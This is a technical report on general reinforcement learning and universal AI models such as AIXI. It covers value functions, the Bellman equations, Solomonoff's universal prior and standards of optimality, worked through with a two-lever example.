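# Reinforcement learning as the common basis of universal AGI models, and what self-improvement means in them

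## The interaction loop that these models share

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment it does not know at first. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at that moment. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so it has to find out which behaviour brings the most reward over time. Programs that learn in this way have played backgammon, Go and many Atari video games.

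The same scheme is the starting point for a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle a very wide range of tasks. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) called reinforcement learning the best formal model then available of an AI that surpasses humans in all areas. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) still took their account of the upper limit of machine intelligence from this theory.

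The theory initially assumes unlimited computing power. That would make chess or Go trivial, since a program could follow every line of play to its end. The general problem is still hard, as Leike points out, because the agent has to discover what kind of environment it is in, and it may lose reward while doing so.

### One step of the loop

Time runs in numbered steps. At step $t$:

1. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set.
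2. The environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$.
3. The action and the percept join the record of everything so far, and step $t+1$ begins.

That record is the history. Just before step $t$ it reads $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$.

Leike gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The history is all the data the robot has ever sent or received.

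Two functions describe the two sides. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action after each possible history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each percept after each possible history and action. Multiplying these along the way gives the probability of any particular course of events:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\, \nu(e_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)$$

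A policy in this sense specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including histories in which things went badly and the agent changed its behaviour. One fixed policy therefore already includes all the learning the agent will ever do, which is why Leike usually treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. This matters for the question of whether such an agent improves *itself*, because its behaviour can get much better while the function $\pi$ stays the same.

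The line between agent and environment is a simplification. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the environment as everything outside the agent. This works for a chess program but less well for a robot, because the computer that runs the robot's policy is part of the physical world the robot acts on.

### Return, value and the Bellman equation

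An agent that cared only about the next reward would never make an investment. The theory therefore scores a whole future, by its return. In the form that Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use, the return from step $t$ onwards is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by it. Without discounting or something similar, the sum of rewards over an endless future could be infinite, and two policies with infinite sums would be hard to compare. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front of the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The return is then a weighted average of the rewards, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return does too. Restricting rewards to that range loses little generality, because multiplying them all by the same positive number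 or adding the same number to each doesn't change which policies are best.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. All rewards from $H$ steps ahead onwards have a combined weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards from 44 steps ahead onwards together carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Genewein and colleagues note that a task without a fixed end has no uniquely right trade-off between near and distant rewards, so whoever defines the agent has to choose one.

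Policies and environments may both involve chance, so the agent can only aim at the return it expects on average. The value of a policy is that expected return after a given history, and the action-value is the expected return when the agent first takes a given action and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[R_t \mid h_{<t}\right] \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}, a_t) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[R_t \mid h_{<t} a_t\right]$$

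The Bellman equations tie these two quantities together:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}, a_t)$$

$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) \left[(1-\gamma)\, r_t + \gamma\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t} a_t e_t)\right]$$

In the first equation, the value of a situation is the average of the action-values, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action. In the second, the value of an action is the immediate reward, weighted by $1-\gamma$, plus the value of the resulting situation, weighted by $\gamma$. Together, the equations express the value of an endless future in terms of one step and the value of the situation that follows.

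The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the highest value any policy can achieve, and an optimal policy achieves it after every history by always taking an action with the highest optimal action-value. Such a policy exists whenever rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount weights have a finite sum. These equations do not require the environment to be simple. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) likewise defines value on histories, and characterises the optimal value and action-value as the only bounded functions that satisfy the Bellman equations for optimal behaviour.

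### Two levers

The rest of this report uses a small example in which an agent faces two levers. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever R always gives a reward of 1 if the agent is in world A and 0 if it is in world B. The agent has nothing to observe, so the reward is the only information in each percept. The discount factor is 0.9, which gives the present step a weight of 0.1 and all later steps together a weight of 0.9.

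Suppose first that the agent knows it is in world A. Pulling L forever is worth 0.5, and pulling R forever is worth 1. Pulling L once and R ever after is worth

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.95$$

The second Bellman equation gives 0.95 as the action-value of L for an agent whose policy is to pull R. One wasted step lowers the value by only 0.05. The same calculation gives the value of other plans in either world.

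| Plan | Worth in world A | Worth in world B |
|---|---|---|
| L forever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R forever | 1 | 0 |
| L once, then R forever | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| R once, then R if it paid 1 and L if it paid 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

The plan in the last row is a single fixed policy, but its actions depend on the history, so it leads to different behaviour in the two worlds. An agent that knows which world it is in does not need this plan. It faces a planning problem, which means it can find the best policy by calculation alone. The agent has something to learn only when it does not know whether it is in A or B.

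### What ordinary reinforcement learning assumes

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1} a_t)$$

The latest observation then contains everything relevant about the past, and researchers call it the state. Values are now functions of states, and an algorithm can estimate them by visiting each state many times. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* relates the framework to a familiar tension in AI between breadth of application and mathematical tractability.

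General reinforcement learning gives up tractability to cover a broader range of environments. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) drops the assumptions that the environment is Markov, fully observable, and ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Full observation fails even in ordinary settings. In Leike's example, a supermarket shopper has to remember what is missing at home because nothing on the shelves shows it. In the lever example, each world on its own is a "bandit", the simplest kind of MDP, with no observations and a reward that depends only on the lever. But an agent that does not know which world it is in still needs a memory. If it pulls R and then L, its latest percept is a reward of 0.5, which it would have received in either world, so it has to remember the reward from R to identify its world.

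A common intermediate model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state follows the Markov rule and the agent receives only partial information about it. If the number of hidden states may be infinite, a POMDP can represent any environment, because the entire history can serve as the state. However, the history grows with every step, so no state in this representation ever recurs, and methods that rely on returning to each state many times cannot be used.

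Dropping the assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes changes the problem more than dropping full observation does. An Atari game restarts after each loss, so a learning program can lose thousands of times and keep improving. A robot that drives off a cliff can't use anything it learns from the fall. In the lever example, suppose the first pull of R in world B jams the whole machine, which then pays 0 for good. Trying R in world B would now be worth 0 instead of 0.45, and no later action could recover the loss. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, traces many of the theory's negative results to traps of this kind, because an agent that does not know beforehand which actions lead into a trap may have no safe way of finding out.

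Leike still assumes that the true environment belongs to the class of environments the agent considers. For the largest class in common use, this means that some computer program could generate the environment's behaviour. Genewein and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, given the widely accepted conjecture that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process with finite resources.

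### Exploring, modelling and learning from one's own actions

Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration means taking some other action to learn. In the original two-lever example, the agent knows which world it is in after pulling R once. Compared with always pulling L, trying R once loses 0.05 in world B and makes a gain of 0.5 possible in world A. Whether the agent should try R depends on how likely it thinks each world is. In larger problems one trial is rarely conclusive, and Leike concludes that there is no generally clear way to balance exploration and exploitation.

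A model-based agent learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, without predicting the environment. Model-based methods tend to need less data but more computation. Practical reinforcement learning has mostly been model-free, but according to Kim and Lee, every established optimal agent in the general theory before theirs was model-based.

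On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, while off-policy learning uses the same experience to estimate the value of a different policy, usually the optimal one. An agent that only ever pulls L can learn the exact value of pulling L and still have no evidence about R.

### The universalist approach and its models

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, included this style of theory in his classification of the field. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) described a spectrum of designs with symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist characteristics. Wlodek Duch had already used the first three terms in a 2008 survey, and Goertzel added the universal approach, as he recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023).

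Symbolic designs reason with explicit symbols that stand for things in the world. Emergentist designs are meant to produce abstract thought from simpler processes, such as the activity of a neural network, and Goertzel broadly places today's large language models in this group. Hybrid designs combine the two. A universalist first defines an agent that would be extraordinarily intelligent if it had an unrealistic amount of computing power, then treats practical systems as specialisations of it. The universalist label has come into some use. *The Artificial Scientist* (Bennett, 2021) discusses universalist approaches alongside logicist and emergentist ones, and concludes that a unified or hybrid approach is necessary.

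Goertzel doubts the second half of the universalist programme, which is to scale the universal agent down to a feasible size. He argues that this would take approximations so clever that they would amount to new approaches to AGI. Genewein and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. On either view, we can learn more from the universal agent about what general intelligence would require than about how to build it.

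This report refers repeatedly to four models of this kind. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the action with the highest expected return in a weighted average of all computable environments. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own future actions. AIQI, which Kim and Lee proposed, is model-free, meaning that it predicts its own returns without modelling the environment. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, may rewrite any part of its own program once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its original measure of success. It is the only one of the four whose definition lets the agent change its own code.

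## AIXI: one reward-maximising agent for every computable environment

AIXI is a policy for an agent that knows only that some computer program could generate its environment. Marcus Hutter expanded the definition into a book in 2005. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) traces it to two older theories. The agent predicts what will happen using Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, and chooses its actions using Richard Bellman's theory of sequential decisions, from the 1950s.

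### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's problem was to find the probability that the next bit of a sequence is a 1, given the bits so far. It involved no actions. A Bayesian lists the possible sources of the sequence, gives each a weight in advance, and revises the weights as the data come in. This method does not specify which sources belong on the list or how much weight each should have at the start.

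Solomonoff put every program on the list. More exactly, he fixed a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has the right program, and counted each of its programs as a hypothesis. A program that is $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Another way to arrive at these weights is to toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine with such a random program produces an output that begins with $x$:

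$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. No program in the sum is the beginning of another, so no sequence of coin tosses is counted twice.

Hutter links this prior to two old maxims. The sum includes all the programs, in line with Epicurus's teaching that one should keep every hypothesis that agrees with the evidence. Shorter programs get more weight, in line with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of a million ones has a low complexity, while a typical random string of a million bits has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

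Learning then consists of eliminating every program that predicts a new bit incorrectly. The remaining programs keep their weights. The probability of a particular next bit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output that bit next.

The predictor can make only a limited number of serious mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the true sequence. Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the surviving weight falls by at least half. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-1000}$, because the true program always survives, so this can happen at most 1,000 times in the whole infinite sequence.

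Although each program is deterministic, the prior also covers random sources. For example, some programs consist of a short instruction to copy, followed by the bits to be copied. If the instruction takes $c$ bits, these programs together give every sequence of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-c} \times 2^{-n}$, which is the sequence's probability under a fair coin multiplied by the constant $2^{-c}$. Solomonoff proved a bound on the prediction error for random sources, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states for any computable source $\mu$ with binary output. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over the source's randomness and summed over all time, are at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Hutter concludes that Solomonoff solved sequence prediction universally, if one ignores how much computation it takes.

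Many papers instead write the prior as a mixture $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$, in which each hypothesis $\nu$ is a probability distribution. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction.

Hutter represents an agent's hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions as programs that read the agent's actions and write percepts. In the two-lever example, suppose the agent considers only two programs, one of 3 bits for world A and one of 2 bits for world B. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/4. Dividing each by the total of 3/8 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. Pulling L leaves these probabilities unchanged because both programs output a reward of 0.5, while pulling R eliminates one of the programs.

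### Planning through a tree of possible futures

To choose an action, the agent compares the futures that could follow each option. These form a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's percepts. The agent calculates values backwards from the end of the tree, taking the highest value at each of its own choices and averaging over the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities, at each of the environment's responses. This procedure, called expectimax, is the same calculation as the Bellman equations for optimal behaviour, except that it stops at a last step, the agent's horizon.

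With the levers and a horizon of three steps, adding up the rewards without discounting, the tree is small enough to work through:

- If the agent starts with R, it receives 1 with probability 1/3. It then pulls R twice more, for a total of 3. With probability 2/3 it receives 0 and then pulls L twice, for a total of 1. The average is about 1.67.
- If the agent starts with L, it receives 0.5 and learns nothing. The best it can expect from the remaining two steps is 1, so the total is 1.5.

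The agent should start with R. This conclusion depends on maximising and averaging in the order in which things happen. An agent that had to choose all three actions in advance could not react to the reward from R, so it could do no better than three pulls of L, for a total of 1.5. If the calculation let the agent choose after all the uncertainty had gone, it would give a total of 2, which no policy can achieve without knowing the world beforehand.

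### The AIXI formula

AIXI carries out this calculation with the universal prior over environments. In the notation of the interaction loop, Hutter's formula for its action at step $t$ fits on one line:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_t + \dots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- $q$ is a program for an environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.
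- $U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}$ is the condition for including $q$ in the sum. Here $a_{1:m}$ stands for all the actions from step 1 to step $m$, and $e_{1:m}$ for all the percepts. When the universal machine $U$ runs $q$ on these actions, it must produce exactly these percepts. The actions and percepts before step $t$ are those of the real history, so any program that contradicts the history drops out.
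- $r_t + \dots + r_m$ is the total reward from the present step to the last step $m$.
- Each $\sum_{e_k}$ adds up the possible percepts at step $k$. Together with the program weights, this produces the average.
- Each $\max_{a_k}$ stands for the agent's best choice at a future step $k$, once it has seen the percepts up to that point.
- $\arg\max_{a_t}$ picks out the action with the highest value at the present step. If several actions tie, any fixed rule can decide between them.

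The programs must also produce each percept without depending on actions the agent has yet to take. The formula doesn't divide the weights by their total, because dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change which action is best.

With discounting in place of a fixed last step, the definition that Kim and Lee use is even shorter:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h_{<t}, a)$$

Here $\xi$ is the mixture environment, the weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers possible, and $Q^*_\xi$ is the optimal action-value in it.

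AIXI uses the same formula at every step. Only the history changes, and with it the set of programs consistent with that history. AIXI has no separate learning rule to adjust.

AIXI can generalise from the past to situations it has never met, because a short program that fits its history also makes predictions about those situations. It needs to do this because it will almost never see the same thing twice. Hutter considers an agent whose percepts and actions take around $2^{16}$ bits per step, roughly a small image, and whose life lasts at most about $2^{32}$ steps. There are then around $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, far more than the agent could encounter.

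### Why AIXI tries the other lever

With the discount factor of 0.9, the plan of trying R once and then keeping the better lever is worth 1 in world A and 0.45 in world B. If A has probability 1/3, the plan is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.45 \approx 0.633$$

Pulling R now is worth about 0.63 and pulling L forever is worth 0.5, so AIXI pulls R. R has the lower expected reward at this step, 1/3 against 0.5, but this step has a weight of only 0.1, so the loss is about 0.017. What the agent learns from the pull raises the total value of later steps by 0.15. Pulling L once before trying R would be worth 0.62, slightly less than pulling R now.

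More generally, let $p$ be the probability of world A. Trying R is better than staying with L if

$$p + 0.45\,(1-p) > 0.5$$

which holds whenever $p$ is greater than 1/11. An agent that counted only the next reward would try R only if $p$ were greater than 1/2. For any discount factor $\gamma$ the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would try R at any probability above 1/101. The more the future counts, the more a piece of information is worth.

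This calculation gives no reward for exploring. Many practical learning programs need an addition such as a rule that sometimes picks a random action or a bonus for new experiences. In AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues explain, an exploratory action has a high value if its result is likely to help the agent collect more reward later. AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, which in the lever example happens after one pull of R.

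Aslanides demonstrated the difference with small simulated agents in a maze. Some of them valued unpredictable percepts for their own sake. When the maze contained a source of random noise, these agents stayed near it instead of exploring.

He also tested two Bayesian agents that sought ordinary reward, both restricted variants of AIXI but with different sets of hypotheses. Each was placed in a ten-by-ten maze with a single dispenser that gave reward with probability 0.75. One agent assumed from the start that there was exactly one dispenser, and it stopped searching after finding it. The other treated each tile as independent, so it kept exploring the remaining tiles after finding the dispenser and collected less reward on average. Even in the same maze, how much such an agent explores depends on which hypotheses it considers possible.

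AIXI can therefore also explore too little. In the lever example, only the difference in program length matters. If A's program is three bits longer than B's, A has a probability of 1/9 and the agent tries R. If it is four bits longer, the probability is 1/17, which is below the threshold, and the agent pulls L. Pulling L gives it no information, so the probability stays at 1/17 and the agent pulls L forever. This is the best policy by the agent's own weights, even though it loses half the available reward at every step if the world is A.

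Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities for the actions it takes. To choose well, AIXI also needs good predictions for the actions it doesn't take, which the proof doesn't guarantee. For example, the agent that stays with L predicts every percept correctly but never finds out about R.

### What the definition leaves open

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free". The "nearly" is justified because whoever defines the agent still has to choose a horizon and a universal machine.

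Hutter considers the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice. A fixed lifetime $m$ works if someone knows how long the agent will run. Discounting by a constant factor $\gamma$ avoids specifying a last step, but it introduces an arbitrary time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Another option is to let the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. Hutter remarks that people of age $k$ usually don't plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years. He preferred a discount of $2^{-K(k)}$ at step $k$. The agent's horizon then grows faster than any computable function of its age.

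Removing the horizon can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter imagines a job in which $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work earn $l$ days of holiday. Work gives no reward, and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. With a longer life, it should work longer before its holiday. An agent with an infinite life and no discounting can always do better by working one more day, so it never takes a holiday and its total reward is 0. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly, because the problem is its goal.

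The choice of universal machine affects the length of every program. Any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexities by no more than a constant. This constant can matter, although theorists often treat it as harmless in the long run. In the lever example, one extra bit can decide whether an agent ever tries R, and an interpreter may take many bits. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that with some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

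Even after these choices, AIXI is a definition, not a usable program. Its actions are computable only in the limit, which means an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

### Other problems as choices of environment and reward

Hutter claims that AIXI applies to more than what people normally call reinforcement learning. He holds that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence amount to maximising some measure of success, so a theory of reward-maximising agents can cover them. He supports this by restating four standard types of problem in terms of the interaction loop.

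| Problem | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a sequence of bits | A guess at the next bit | None needed | 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one |
| Playing a game such as chess | A move | The opponent's reply | 0 during the game, then the result |
| Minimising a function $f$ | An input $y$ to try | The value $f(y)$, or nothing | $-f(y)$ |
| Learning from a teacher's examples | An answer | A solved example or an open question | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |

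In each translation, Hutter first assumes that the agent knows the environment's probabilities, and shows that maximising reward leads to the same behaviour as the standard optimal method for that type of problem. He then replaces the known environment with the universal mixture, which turns the agent into AIXI. AIXI does not know what type of problem it faces and has to work that out from its percepts.

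**Sequence prediction.** When the agent knows the source of the sequence, its best policy is to guess the more probable bit each time. Planning ahead brings no advantage, because the guesses don't affect the sequence. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter reports that the agent does not behave exactly like Solomonoff's predictor when the source is unknown.

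The reason is that AIXI also has to consider environments in which its guesses do affect what happens next, or in which every guess fails. Solomonoff's predictor divides its weight between two possible next bits, so the bit it guesses has at least half the weight, and a mistake removes that share. For AIXI, most of the weight may belong to programs that output a reward of 0 for either guess. The programs that predicted a reward for its guess may have only a small share, so a mistake may eliminate very little.

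This weakens what Hutter could prove. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 20 mistakes. Hutter's bound for AIXI is on the order of $2^{20}$, about a million, and his proof covers only deterministic sequences and a version of the agent that looks one step ahead. He suspected that the true number was much closer to 20, because he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI did worse. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he still found it curious that only weak and limited results existed. The gap has become more interesting since then because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is now the primary method of pre-training frontier AI systems.

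Using rewards instead of correct answers can also discard information. No information is lost when the answers are bits, because a wrong guess of 0 means that the answer was 1. But suppose there are a million possible answers, the same one is always right, and the agent receives only the reward. Each wrong guess then rules out only one answer, and Hutter shows that any agent may need almost a million attempts in the worst case. A predictor that saw the right answer after its first guess could repeat it from then on.

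If the agent knows that its opponent in a game always makes the best reply, the average over the opponent's moves has only one term, the reply that is worst for the agent. Expectimax then alternates maxima and minima, which makes it minimax, the standard optimal strategy for games such as chess. AIXI starts without knowing the rules or the opponent. In an account he describes as informal, Hutter expects that it would first learn which moves are illegal, if these lose the game at once, and then learn to put off defeat for longer and longer. Eventually it would win some games by luck, or guess that what is bad for one side is good for the other. It could also exploit a weak opponent, which minimax does not try to do.

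The difficulty is that a win, loss or draw carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of information. If the agent had to learn 1,000 bits about a game from results alone, it would need at least 631 games. In practice it would need far more, because a beginner loses almost every game. If it won one game in a hundred and lost the rest, each result would carry about 0.08 bits on average, and it would need more than 12,000 games. Hutter therefore suggests rewarding good individual moves or starting with simpler games.

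The translation can also change the goal slightly. If the agent plays one game after another for a fixed total number of moves, a long game leaves fewer moves for winning others. A strong player then has a reason to keep games short, and may prefer a quick draw to a slow win. An agent meant to win each game would need a different reward.

**Function minimisation** problems include finding a cheap way to build a car, a molecule that tastes of strawberry, or a painting that a certain person likes. The agent tries an input and learns its value. Hutter uses a small example to show why the agent has to look ahead. A function has two inputs, and its value at each is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries one input and gets 2. The other input has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next value will repeat its first choice forever.

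Looking further ahead changes the answer, as it did with the levers. Trying the other input is 0.5 worse on average, but the agent can then keep the better of the two. That has an expected value of 1.75, which is 0.25 better at each later step, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than two steps remain.

The instruction to "find the minimum" doesn't specify how much each attempt should count. The agent might minimise the sum of all the values it obtains, the value of its final attempt, or something in between that gives later attempts more weight. Hutter thinks that the final attempt matters in most applications, such as the search for a molecule, but that the sum may suit the paintings, since the person has to look at every one. A reward function has to specify how attempts count, and the choice affects how much the agent explores.

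For some problems, the translation also removes what made them hard. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of towns. The length of any given route is easy to calculate, and the problem is hard only because there are so many routes. An agent that knew the distances and had unlimited computing power would give the right answer at once. Hutter concedes that turning this problem into a task for AIXI replaces a hard computation with an impossible one. His approach is more useful when the function is unknown or inaccessible, as with the paintings.

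**Supervised learning.** A teacher shows the agent solved examples, such as pictures with the names of the objects in them, and sometimes leaves out the name for the agent to supply. AIXI has no special mechanism for learning from examples, but Hutter argues that it would learn from them because they are part of its observations. The programs with the most weight are short ones that reproduce the history, and after enough examples a short program has to contain the rule that connects pictures with names. The rewards then have to teach the agent only a small addition that uses this rule to look up the missing name, and this addition takes a fixed number of bits however complicated the rule is.

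Without the examples, the rewards would have to convey the whole rule $R$, which takes about $K(R)$ bits. Because most early answers are wrong, each early reward carries little information, so learning could take far more than $K(R)$ steps. This explains how an agent that receives only rewards can still benefit from richer kinds of teaching.

Hutter offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof, and it assumes that the environment is suitably well behaved. The translation also removes the built-in aim of a standard supervised learning program, which is to match the teacher's answers. AIXI has to learn from its rewards to match them, and it would learn to give different answers if the rewards favoured those.

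## What "optimal" and "intelligent" mean for a universal agent

In 2003 Hutter claimed that AIXI was universally optimal. Whether this is true depends on what "optimal" means. The most obvious standard is to achieve the optimal value $V^*_\mu$ from the first step in every environment $\mu$, but no agent can do this without knowing $\mu$ in advance. With the two levers, starting with L loses 0.05 if the world is A, and starting with R loses 0.05 if the world is B. Theorists have therefore tried weaker standards. One is so weak that every policy meets it, and AIXI fails several of the others.

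### The highest average score

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest value in the mixture environment. AIXI meets this standard by definition.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same average to define intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from a definition in words: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives a policy $\pi$ the score

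$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's value in environment $\mu$ from the first step, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is that environment's weight in the universal prior. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit removes the need to choose a discount factor. Leike uses a discounted version, which suits the levers better.

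Suppose the two lever worlds are the only environments. If A needs 3 bits and B needs 2, their weights are 1/8 and 1/4. Pulling L forever is worth 0.5 in both worlds, so it scores $\tfrac18 \times 0.5 + \tfrac14 \times 0.5 = 0.1875$. Pulling R forever scores $\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 0.125$. On another universal machine, A might need 6 bits, which would change the scores.

| Policy | A needs 3 bits, B needs 2 | A needs 6 bits, B needs 2 |
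|---|---|---|
| L forever | 0.188 | 0.133 |
| R forever | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| R once, then the better lever | 0.238 | 0.128 |

The total weight differs between the columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The most intelligent policy is to test R on the first machine and to pull L forever on the second.

In each column the winner is what AIXI would do with those weights. This has to be so, because averaging a policy's values over all environments gives the same number as its value in the averaged environment:

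$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

AIXI is the policy that maximises the right-hand side, so it also maximises the left. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

The measure orders simpler agents plausibly. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner would score higher by recording which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeating that action. A learner that also remembers the previous step can master an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. One that looks two steps ahead can give up a small reward to climb a playground slide and collect a larger reward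 on the way down. For more sophisticated agents, Legg and Hutter concede that proving which scores higher is usually difficult.

### Pareto optimality excludes nothing

Another standard, Pareto optimality, uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If A and B are the only worlds, always pulling R is not Pareto optimal, because trying R once and then keeping the better lever does equally well in A and better in B.

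Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that *every* policy is Pareto optimal once the class contains all computable environments. To see why, add a world C in which the first pull of R gives a reward of 0. If the agent then pulls R again, it gets 1 at every step from then on. If it pulls L, it gets 0 forever. Always pulling R is worth 0.9 in C, while the policy that switched to L is worth 0, so the policy that switched no longer does at least as well in every world.

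The same construction shows that any rival that does better than a given policy in one environment does worse in another. To do better anywhere, the rival must choose a different action after some finite history. A program can reproduce that history, then reward the original policy's choice forever and punish the rival's.

### Learning to act optimally in the long run

An agent may start badly and still learn to act well. To capture this, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards that compare the policy's value at each step with the optimal value after the same history.

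- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** in every environment $\mu$ of the class, the gap $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ converges to zero.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** in every environment of the class, the average gap converges to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

An agent that meets only the weak standard may make serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a shrinking fraction of its time.

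Hutter had earlier called a policy "self-optimising" if its value converges to the best attainable value. He proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising if the class of environments admits such a policy. *Universal Intelligence* cites this theorem as proof that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can.

Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because its original wording did not make clear whose actions produce the history. A Bayesian agent that takes over after another policy has explored enough will know enough to act well, but an agent that has produced its own history may have explored too little.

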